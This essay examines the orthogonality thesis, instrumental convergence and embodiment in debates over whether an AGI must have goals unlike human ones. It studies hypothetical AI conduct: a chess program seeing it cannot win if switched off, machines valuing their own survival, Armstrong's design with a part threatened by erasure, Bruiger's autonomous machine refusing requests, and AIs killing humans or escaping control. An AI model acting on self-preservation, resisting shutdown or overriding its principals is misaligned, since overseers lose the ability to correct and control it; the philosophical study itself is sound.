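# Must a general intelligence have goals different from human goals, and does it need a body?

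## What is being claimed about intelligence, goals and bodies?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system that can achieve goals or solve problems across a wide range of situations, including new ones. Writers disagree about whether such a system must have goals different from human goals and whether it needs a body. Some think that a truly general system would be autonomous, and that an autonomous system has its own goals, which could not be ours. Others think that intelligence can serve nearly any goal, including human ones, or that systems trained on human writing learn human values along with human knowledge. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use the same words in different senses, especially "goal", "agent" and "embodied".

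### General intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter condensed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence into a single, widely used definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

An environment can be a game, a puzzle or the physical world. The agent sends it actions and receives observations and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. A tester cannot assume that the agent understands language, so the tester uses rewards to convey the goal, as an animal trainer uses treats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps them. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while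 and changes the guess.

From this set-up they build a formula for the intelligence of any agent:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, again from the history so far.
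- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could work out and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Every extra bit of program halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one a weight of about one in a million.

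The sum needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well in one environment, which carries only a small weight, and badly everywhere else. It therefore scores lower than an almost trivial learner that keeps a table of which actions worked well after which observations and picks the one that looks best 90% of the time. This is intended, because the formula measures breadth.

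Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can depend on which reference computer is used to measure program length. Neither problem affects the one-sentence version of the definition.

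The bigger gap, for a dispute about goals, is that the formula has no term for where a goal comes from or whom it serves. The reward comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter admit that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they fold it into the environment for convenience. They also point out that a perfect agent in control of its own rewards would give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. So a high score means that a system is good at getting whatever earns reward. We can't tell from the score whether the same system would pursue anything if nobody had set up rewards.

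Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, objects to leaving goal-setting out of the definition of intelligence, because solving problems is a different skill from finding and setting the problems worth solving. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, instead count the ability to create new goals as a human trait and not as part of intelligence, so a program that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it follows them effectively. Whether an AGI must set its own goals therefore depends largely on whether general intelligence is defined to include goal-setting.

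### Goals, and whose they are

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a goal as a representation that steers behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it and that combines with new knowledge. Someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon will train, eat well and turn up at the start. If she also wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps, she will start stretching. A goal differs from a desire, which may never affect behaviour, and from a habit, which may carry on after it has stopped making sense. To test whether a rat is acting on a goal or a habit, psychologists move the water in a maze and watch whether the rat keeps running to the old place.

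The runner's stretching is an instrumental goal, something she pursues because it helps with another goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Everything else the agent does is tailored to its final goals, according to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that humans mostly seem to value their own survival for its own sake, while an artificial agent might care about surviving only because it helps the agent achieve its final goals.

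That paper also introduced two terms that recur throughout the debate. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation.

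An assigned goal comes from a system's makers or users, while a goal of its own arises from the system's own needs or choices. A hypothetical case from Ma and Narayanan shows why it helps to focus on final goals. A person tells a language model with internet access to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The model looks at its tools, decides to sell code fixes or small programs, compares the returns and drops whatever pays badly. It has chosen several instrumental goals that nobody gave it, but its final goal is still the one it received.

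This imagined system is an agent in the ordinary sense because it chooses actions in pursuit of a goal over time, whereas a tool performs the task at hand and stops. Writers draw this line in different places. Legg and Hutter count anything that turns a history into actions as an agent, including Deep Blue. For Bruiger, an agent acts on its own behalf, and a guided missile is only a tool because the goal it seeks belongs to the people who built it. "An agent with purely assigned goals" is therefore nearly a contradiction in Bruiger's usage, but the normal case in Legg and Hutter's. Machine learning blurs the line further. Bruiger's earlier essay, *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018), places neural networks in an ambiguous zone between tools and agents, because people design them at the start but then can no longer trace what they do.

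### Four things people mean by a body

Several surveys of the word "embodiment", including *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) and *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021), start from six notions that the researcher Tom Ziemke listed in 2003. Four senses of the word matter to whether an AGI needs a body.

The weakest sense of having a body is running on physical hardware. Every program does that, so if it were enough, every AI program would have a body. Ma and Narayanan don't count it, because they hold that a program's behaviour depends on its logic and not on the machine that runs it. Bruiger treats running on hardware as necessary but far from sufficient.

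In a more familiar sense, having a body means having sensors and motors, as a robot does. People usually mean this when they say that a chatbot has no body.

A system can also be said to have a body if it acts in an environment that acts back on it, even a simulated one. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats embodiment as a matter of degree. A simulated learner is slightly embodied because events in its environment change its later behavior. It would be more embodied if, for example, it had to collect some resource to keep its eyesight. Living organisms are the most embodied, since almost any part of them can change with the state of the physical world.

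The most demanding sense of embodiment is being a living system that must continually produce and maintain itself, which biologists and philosophers call autopoiesis. A cell keeps rebuilding the parts that keep it going, whereas a car factory produces cars. Many who hold that intelligence needs a body mean this kind of body and would not accept a robot. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that only the constant work of maintaining the body's function and integrity counts, not having a body or moving it through space.

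| | Physical hardware | Sensors and motors | Environment it acts in | Must maintain itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | yes | no | simulated | no |
| Simulated creature that goes blind without food | yes | simulated | simulated | only by a rule of the simulation |
| Warehouse robot | yes | yes | real | no |
| Bacterium | its own cell | yes | real | yes |

It is hard to say whether a simulated creature is embodied. Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program which cannot move through physical space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* reserves the living sense of embodiment for physical systems, because only physical forces pose a real threat to a system's organisation. The two works disagree about whether a danger programmed into a simulation is a real danger.

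People can easily talk past each other about whether intelligence needs a body. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world and deny that intelligence needs it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which belongs to a tradition that ties thinking to the activity of living bodies, holds that without a self-sustaining body there is no autonomous system "in the enactive sense". Both claims could be true. Ma and Narayanan do think intelligence requires grounding, meaning whatever ties symbols to the things they stand for, but a system could conceivably have that without having a body in any but the weakest sense.

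### Can differ, probably will, or must

The claim that an AI's goals differ from human goals can mean that they could differ, are likely to differ or must differ, and each version needs a different kind of support.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. He writes "could in principle", and adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal, including one that respects humans. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* argues for a wide range of goals at three levels of possibility, first for agents that exist only in theory, then for agents that physics allows, and finally for agents that humans could build.

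A claim about what is likely needs facts about how people build AI systems and what usually results. Bostrom remarks that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. This moves towards a claim about likelihood, because builders often end up with what is easy to build.

The necessity claim is much stronger than the possibility claim. According to *Why AGI Could Not Be Just a Tool*, a system with intelligence as general as a human's could live a life of its own and pursue its own purposes, so it could never be only a tool. A single general system without purposes of its own would refute the necessity claim but not the possibility claim. The paper allows that an AGI with its own purposes might still turn out to be extremely helpful to people. Showing that an AGI would have its own purposes does not establish that they would be opposed to ours.

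### Different in content, or different in whom they serve

Two goals can have the same content but different beneficiaries. Suppose Anna and Ben are in the water and the lifeboat has one place left. Both want to survive, but they are in conflict because each wants to be the one who lives. A lifeguard who wants Ben to live has the same goal as Ben, with the same beneficiary.

A machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one of Bostrom's examples, has a goal that differs from ours in content, and it is hard to say that the goal benefits anybody. A machine that wanted above all to keep itself running would instead want something very human, but for itself. Bruiger makes a similar point about slavery. He says that however devoted a slave may be to the master, the slave's goal is to live, and he expects the same of artificial agents. The master wants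 to live too. So someone who says that an AGI's goals "could not be ours" may mean that it would care about things no human cares about, or that it would care about familiar things on its own behalf, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. Neither difference necessarily leads to conflict, since even the sand-counting machine would conflict with us only if it needed something that we need.

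Human goals also differ from person to person. Bruiger argues in *The Value Alignment Problem* (2021) that human values are hard to formulate without ambiguity and inconsistent between groups. A machine that served its owner's wishes perfectly would still have goals different from those of the owner's rivals.

### Where the two questions meet

On one view, whether a general intelligence can have its own goals depends on whether it has a living body. Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm gets its target from an external agent. Bruiger argues that what happens matters to an organism because it depends on its surroundings and can die, and that nothing matters to a machine in that way. If they are right, a system has only the goals that people assign to it unless it has a living body, which would give it an interest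 in its own survival from the start. Ma and Narayanan disagree that being alive is special. They treat survival as one difficult, long-running goal among others, and hold that motivation requires only a way of ranking states of the world as better or worse, with the ranking tied to something outside the program.

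## Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It is the best-known reason to think that a highly intelligent machine might not share human goals. It is equally a reason to think that such a machine could share them, though this gets less attention. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with these two axes, almost every point would represent a possible agent.

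### What "more or less" leaves out

Bostrom hedges twice because some combinations may be impossible. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. It might also lack the processing power to connect the goal to its decisions, in which case it would hardly have the goal at all. An intelligent agent that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

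Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the thesis is false if we take it literally. He rules out goals that would cripple the agent, such as one whose description fills five planets or one that takes twenty years to look up. He also rules out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as proving a mathematical statement that, by construction, a more intelligent version of the agent could not prove. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He doesn't argue the case of unintelligent agents separately, since it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent.

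None of this affects the goals people argue about. A system of moderate size could represent the goal of treating patients or counting sand, and neither goal is about the system's own intelligence.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence, by which he means only skill at planning and prediction, from being reasonable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be very intelligent. He might, for example, be very good at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

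### One planner, two goals

Suppose a town owns an empty workshop and asks a planning program what to do with it. For each plan, the program predicts how many patients would get treatment and how many paperclips the workshop would make in a year. It then picks the plan with the highest number for whichever of the two the town has told it to maximise. The table shows the program's predictions with a rough model of the town and with a good one, whose forecasts come true.

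| Plan | Patients, rough forecast | Patients, good forecast | Paperclips, rough forecast | Paperclips, good forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic that fills the building | 900 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Base for a mobile clinic | 700 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory running day and night | 10 | 20 | 5 million | 2 million |
| Factory with two shifts and regular maintenance | 10 | 10 | 3 million | 3 million |

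The program picks the big clinic when it has the rough model and the goal of treating patients. It predicts that the clinic will treat 900 patients, but the clinic would treat only 400 because the town has too few nurses. If the town changes the goal to making paperclips, the same program picks the factory that never stops. It predicts 5 million paperclips, but the factory would make 2 million because the machines would break down.

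The good model includes the nurses and the machines. With it, the program picks the mobile clinic if it is maximising patients and the two-shift factory if it is maximising paperclips. Better prediction brings 300 more patients in the first case and a million more paperclips in the second. Knowing about nurses and machines helps with either goal, but it gives the program no reason to switch from one goal to the other.

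The same structure appears in the standard formula for a rational choice:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{s} P(s \mid p)\, U(s)$$

- $p$ is a plan, and $p^{*}$ is the plan that the agent chooses.
- $s$ is a possible outcome.
- $P(s \mid p)$ is the probability that the agent gives to outcome $s$ if it follows plan $p$.
- $U(s)$ is the value of that outcome to the agent, here the number of patients or of paperclips.

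Learning improves $P$, and more computing power lets the agent compare more plans, but neither changes $U$, which contains the goal. Intelligence and goals can therefore vary independently in a system with this design. The example doesn't show that every general intelligence must have this design, and most objections to the thesis start from this limitation.

### Beliefs that don't motivate

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. For example, believing that the bakery closes at six will get you out of the house only if you want bread. Bostrom points out that if Hume was right, the objection fails that a very intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs, such as that cruelty is wrong, and that these beliefs would change what it wants.

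Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom offers three ways for the thesis to survive without it. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. An agent might be highly intelligent without acquiring those motivating beliefs. Or somebody might build a system that steers the world towards a goal without having anything we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

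The appeal to overriding desires is the most convincing of the three, because we know from human life that strong desires can win out over moral beliefs. It is hard to see how a system that knew as much as a general intelligence would miss beliefs that ordinary people acquire. The alien system is conceivable, but we know little else about it.

A recent restatement of the thesis avoids the question of what beliefs can do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that training a system to reason very well from ends to means does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal. The system need not value human welfare or the objective moral good, or be averse to power.

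### From AIXI to machines that people could build

Armstrong begins with scientists, whose morals seem hard to predict from their intelligence. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician, was a murderer. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because scientists are all human and cover only a small range of intelligence, but Armstrong's main argument doesn't depend on it.

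That argument starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far and gives more weight to simpler ones, much as Legg and Hutter's formula does. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is the best possible reward-maximiser up to a constant, and it works with any reward signal. So if we can measure progress towards a goal, we can turn the measurement into a reward, and AIXI will pursue that goal.

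No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong uses it in an argument about agents that could exist. Suppose an AIXI-like being with a given goal had to design a machine that fits inside our universe and serves that goal as well as possible. Its unlimited intelligence would let it find the best design. Because that design fits inside our universe, the machine could exist even though its designer could not. Anyone who denies that such a machine could exist for some goal has to claim that no training regime or evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient agent with that goal, and that a human society with huge resources and a million years to try would fail to design one.

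This step has two weak points. First, the thought experiment assumes that the best machine for a strange goal would be intelligent, but it might be fairly dim. Armstrong can only reply that it would be very odd if there were no way to build a cleverer one. Second, AIXI pursues reward rather than what the reward is supposed to measure. Legg and Hutter noted that a perfect agent in control of its own reward would simply give itself the maximum. Armstrong acknowledges that measuring a goal raises subtle problems but sets them aside. So AIXI supports the claim that any reward signal can go with high intelligence more directly than the claim that any goal can.

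Armstrong assumes that people can build human-level AI and asks what goals they could give it. If the AI, like the town's planner, had a separate slot for its goal, its builders could put any goal in it. Armstrong concedes that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings don't work that way, so he looks for other ways to vary an AI's goals. Human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's motives. Builders could then make those motives more extreme, for example by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour.

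Armstrong proposes building an AI with two parts that act like a gunman and his victim. A person held at gunpoint will do almost anything the gunman demands. The victim's final goal is to stay alive, but the gunman chooses everything else, and fear doesn't make the victim less intelligent. In the AI, a simple part checks progress towards some measurable goal and threatens to erase the rest, which is intelligent and wants to survive. The whole system then works towards whatever the simple part measures.

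The question is harder for superhuman AI, because the process that produces it might shift its goals. Armstrong finds it implausible that all superintelligences built by humans would end up with one of a few goals, since a self-improving AI would then have to lose its original goal even if it saw the change coming and tried to prevent it. He also repeats an example from an online discussion, in which a chess computer would not start feeding the hungry however good it got at chess.

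He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that does nothing but answer questions accurately. A human-level AI with some goal could ask the Oracle what would happen under each plan, then pick the plan that best serves its goal. Together they would make up a superintelligent agent with that goal. The Oracle would work equally well for other goals, just as the town's forecasting model did for helping patients or making paperclips. Someone who rejects the thesis must therefore explain why nobody could build an Oracle, or why nobody could use one for certain purposes.

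Armstrong claims that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of AIs that humans build, but he does not claim to have proved that people could build a superintelligence with any goal. He may not have shown even the weaker claim, since he mostly argues against a very strong version of the opposing view, on which goals change despite every effort to preserve them. His arguments may not rule out a mild tendency for intelligent systems to drift towards certain goals.

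*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for moving from the claim that hostile AI is theoretically possible to treating it as likely. A commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* similarly argues that the thesis holds for machines that could exist in principle, but that some combinations of intelligence and goal are much easier to build than others. Armstrong would be unlikely to object, since he thinks the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

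### Would a general intelligence question its goal?

The town's planner never evaluates whether paperclips are worth making. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) think a general intelligence might well do so. Their paper, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, responds to a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

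They say that "intelligence" in the premise about control means general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human abilities and more. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Since the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow.

The obvious repair is to use the instrumental meaning in both premises. Müller and Cannon reply that a purely instrumental system would stay inside its task. An ordinary chess program knows nothing beyond the board, so it isn't dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and notice, for example, that it can't win if somebody switches it off. People often look beyond a task like this. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. A machine that can consider bank robbery as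 a way to win a board game could presumably also ask whether winning matters.

Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Writers who accept the thesis readily imagine it deciding to bribe its opponent or kill all humans, but not deciding that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

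The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would. But it would need a standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has at that moment is its current goal. If a machine with the goal of making paperclips considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips. It would therefore usually keep its current goal.

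Häggström also denies that the line is arbitrary. He argues that the Go machine can consider any thought that humans can, but needn't accept it. More intelligence makes it harder to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "more wins at Go" to this machine, then it is false that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. The killing doesn't change the number of wins, so its value is exactly zero.

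This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes the large assumption that "better" has no meaning beyond the agent's own goals. Häggström recognises that a moral realist would reject this. He also offers a rather convenient explanation of why humans do change their goals, suggesting that we are confused about our final goals or may not have any. It is at least as natural to say that we have several final goals and sometimes change our minds about their importance.

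Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of general intelligence. If the term includes judging which goals are worth having, as Bruiger would like, then the thesis covers only one part of general intelligence, the skill at reaching goals. But the ability to reflect on goals doesn't determine where reflection leads. Two thoughtful people can spend years considering how to live, and one becomes a monk and the other a surgeon. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to expect that a general intelligence could reconsider its goals, but much weaker reasons to expect it to settle on particular ones.

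Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that objections based on the link between intelligence and moral reasoning misunderstand the sense in which intelligence and goals are independent. An agent can be excellent at moral reasoning and still pursue other goals. Dung expects that a superintelligence with a final goal that is bad for humanity would usually keep that goal, however capable of moral judgement it was.

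### Moral knowledge as a source of goals

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, detect an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. Fox and Shulman argued against this idea in an early paper, *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), which examined three ways intelligence might improve behaviour. An AI might find that good behaviour serves its own interests, it might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each was either insufficient or unlikely to appear unless people designed for it.

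The philosophical case for moral machines needs more than the existence of moral truths. Häggström breaks it down into three assumptions:

- **Moral realism:** there is an objectively true morality, independent of what anyone wants.
- **Moral knowledge:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is. Häggström calls this moral cognitivism, although philosophers more often use that name for the view that moral statements can be true or false.
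- **Moral internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what is right will act on it.

Häggström calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all of them hold, a superintelligent paperclip maker would give up paperclips for whatever morality requires, but if any of them fails, it might not. There could be moral truths that no amount of intelligence can discover, or the machine could discover them and not care. Häggström imagines a machine that learns that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and replies that it cares about the game of Go.

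*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the more hopeful view. It compares moral truths to mathematical ones and argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether its designers liked them or not. But it also says that moral agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. An AI could therefore know what is right and do something else, so the argument depends on a strong form of internalism.

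The usual form of internalism is weaker than the argument requires. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgement and at least a minimal motivation to act on it. Suppose someone on a bus thinks she ought to give up her seat and feels a slight urge to stand, but stays seated. An internalist can accept that her judgement was sincere, because she had some motivation to act on it, though not enough. An AI could likewise make a sincere moral judgement but have only a weak motive to act on it and an overwhelming desire for paperclips. Dung, too, thinks that the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

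An AI might also know a great deal about morality without making any sincere moral judgements, just as an atheist can be an expert on what canon law forbids. It could predict exactly what people would condemn and use this only to anticipate their behaviour. Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent could have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. A realist can answer that such an agent lacks part of general intelligence, which brings back the dispute over definitions.

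Häggström admits that his argument is partly circular. He assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, such as making paperclips, but if the Tall Order is true, a sufficiently intelligent machine can't. He doubts the Tall Order but thinks it deserves a probability above zero. That seems fair, because nobody has shown that moral knowledge could never override an agent's goals, and the argument that it must do so relies on several disputed claims.

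Even if they were all true, an AI might not end up with human goals. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would happen if pleasure were the only thing of value. A machine acting on this would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so it would replace us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would leave us the Milky Way and convert the other galaxies.

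Moral convergence could support the claim that an AGI must have goals different from ours. According to *Against Coercion*, a morally motivated AI would depart from human values only where they fail to match the objective ones. If humans are badly wrong about morality, every sufficiently intelligent agent would have to disagree with us. This argument coherently derives different goals from intelligence alone, but it requires the whole Tall Order and a serious moral error on our part.

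### Learning more about the goal itself

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues against separating $P$ from $U$, because an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world for its meaning and validity. He therefore objects to what he calls the finality argument, which treats the two as separate. According to that argument, a rational agent never gives up its final goal, because it judges every action by that goal, giving it up would make the goal harder to achieve, and no higher goal could justify the change.

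The first problem is what a goal means. A machine that maximises paperclips needs to know what counts as one. If it turned all paper and all people into small pieces of bent wire, nobody could ever clip paper with them, so it is unclear whether they would still be paperclips. An exact technical description doesn't remove the problem, since technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Totschnig asks what we would do today with a centuries-old instruction to do something with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. We could declare the goal meaningless or try to work out what whoever gave it would have wanted.

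This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to fix an AI's behaviour by writing down a goal, but less of one for the orthogonality thesis. A doctor who stops using her usual treatment because she discovers it is harmful hasn't changed her goal of curing patients. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* argues that some goals describe a property that an agent can investigate, and that the thesis does not rule out values converging through such investigation. Two agents that both wanted to do whatever is just could start with different views of slavery and come to agree by learning more, because they began with the same kind of goal. A machine that cared only about paperclips might have to decide what counts as a paperclip, but it would have no reason to converge with them.

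Totschnig considers his point about validity decisive. He argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has force only because it serves some value, and that a goal without such a basis is "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. Philosophers have not settled where values come from. Totschnig surveys four possible sources (the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will) and argues that, whichever is right, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal.

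But an agent might understand that people want a basis for their goals without wanting one for its own. The demand for a basis also has to stop somewhere. If making paperclips must serve a value, we can ask what that value serves, and so on until we reach something the agent simply values, which is what Bostrom means by a final goal. Totschnig could reply that even final goals change as people learn more, as when someone who has devoted her life to God stops believing.

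Häggström discusses a similar case, in which a paperclip maker comes to see that preserving ecosystems is worthier. In his view, this would show that its final goal had never been to make as many paperclips as possible, but to make them until it found something worthier by some deeper standard. This reply preserves the logic of the finality argument. But if any apparent change of final goal proves that the real one was different all along, we can't predict that a machine making paperclips today will want to make them tomorrow.

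This hardly matters for the thesis, because "make paperclips until you find something worthier" is just another goal an intelligent agent could have. Totschnig's arguments do more to show that an AI's goals might be hard to predict than to show that some goals are incompatible with intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects the separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic, because evolved organisms learn what they need to survive.

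### Changing a goal to strike a bargain

A machine may also have good reason to change its final goal, even judged by that goal. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips has enough wire for a million of them. A nearby steel mill could supply much more, but its owners can read the machine's code and refuse to deal with anything that doesn't care about their town. If the machine rewrites itself to care about the town as well as paperclips, it gets the steel and makes 10 million paperclips, so judged by its original goal, it should make the change.

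Pretending wouldn't work, because the owners can see the machine's goal. The bargain benefits the machine only if other agents can at least partly observe its goal and it needs something from them. Bostrom allows for this, noting that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it. An agent might also change its goals because it has preferences about what kind of agent to be, or because storing part of a goal takes more resources than that part is worth.

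Threats can have the same effect as offers. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that wants to protect ecosystems captures a paperclip-making AI and reads its code. It threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the captive adopts the same goal. If the captive obeys, it will build and preserve 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The captive concludes that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

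Häggström notes that the outcome depends on how the captive makes decisions. The captive gives in under the two traditional theories of rational choice, but seems not to under functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. That theory was partly a response to the idea that an agent known to resist blackmail might never be blackmailed.

He and two co-authors have worked through more cases like this. These cases are a problem for the view that intelligence and goals vary independently in every environment. A more intelligent machine understands bargaining better, so it may see a reason to change its goal that a less intelligent one would miss. If many machines compete for scarce resources, each might have to give up a little more of its original goal to attract partners. In the worst case, almost nothing of the original goals would survive, and the remaining machines could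 all have nearly the same goals.

The best reply is that Bostrom's claim doesn't require intelligence and goals to be independent in every environment. A machine that is alone, or powerful enough to ignore everyone else, has no reason to bargain away its goal. So for more or less any goal, there are circumstances in which a highly intelligent agent could have and keep it. Armstrong says explicitly that his version is about which agents can exist, not about whether an agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely over time.

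Another argument is based on survival rather than bargaining. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that reason alone can't force a mind to adopt a goal. But it predicts that when agents improve themselves and compete, those with goals that involve becoming more intelligent, keeping options open and learning about the world will have an advantage. If this process has an end point, the post argues, it is "neither human morality nor paperclips" but intelligence itself. Which goals win depends on the kind of competition, however. If people decided which systems to keep running, the systems most useful to people might win.

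Häggström describes a middle position, which Armstrong suggested to him. An agent's goal may change as the agent reflects, learns and bargains. The agent could eventually settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but on only one if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. In the middle position, there is a moderate number of goals on which agents could settle, and an agent that started near one of them would end up there. Designers would then have some choice about an AI's eventual goals, though less than the orthogonality thesis seems to imply. We can't tell from the arguments so far how many of these stable goals there are, or whether human goals are among them.

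### What this means for the claim that goals must differ

If almost any final goal can go with high intelligence, then human goals can too. They aren't among the exceptions, because human brains can represent them, so they can't be too complex, and wanting to cure a disease or see one's children thrive doesn't depend on how intelligent one is. Armstrong gives the example of a digital copy of a person, a machine that would have general intelligence and human goals from the start. If such a copy is possible, an artificial system does not need non-human goals to be generally intelligent.

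If the thesis is true, the necessity claim can't follow from intelligence alone. Sand-counters and paperclip makers aren't evidence for the claim either, because they show only that an AI's goals could be very different from ours, and the same reasoning shows that they could be the same.

Rejecting the thesis doesn't show that a general intelligence must have goals different from ours either. A machine that thinks about ethics, as Müller and Cannon expect, could come to care about people. Totschnig's general intelligence might revise its goals to be more like ours or less. The bargaining machine moves towards the goals of whoever has something it needs, which for an early AGI would include humans. Of the objections considered here, only the Tall Order would by itself make different goals unavoidable, and only if human values are wrong.

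The claim that an AGI must have goals different from ours depends on a further premise about what an AGI would be besides intelligent. Bruiger, who rejects the orthogonality thesis, tries to supply that premise by appealing to autonomy.

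## Must a fully autonomous system have goals of its own rather than ours?

Bruiger thinks that a machine with fully general intelligence would effectively be an organism, and that organisms act for themselves. He spreads the argument over three papers from 2018 and 2021, but the steps fit together like this:

1. A system with fully general intelligence must be fully autonomous.
2. Only a system that produces and maintains itself is fully autonomous.
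3. Such a system has only one final goal, which is its own existence.
4. So the final goal of a fully general system would be its own existence, and not a goal of ours.

If you asked such a machine to fetch a coffee, it would weigh the request against its own priorities and might refuse.

By contrast, Bruiger says that an AI that does not maintain itself has no motives, and that its goals "could be only those of its programmers". If Deep Blue took over the internet to get better at chess, somebody must have told it to, and the insane decision would be that person's. Bruiger therefore sees an AI as either a tool with its makers' goals or an agent with its own, and rejects the orthogonality thesis because neither can have just any final goal.

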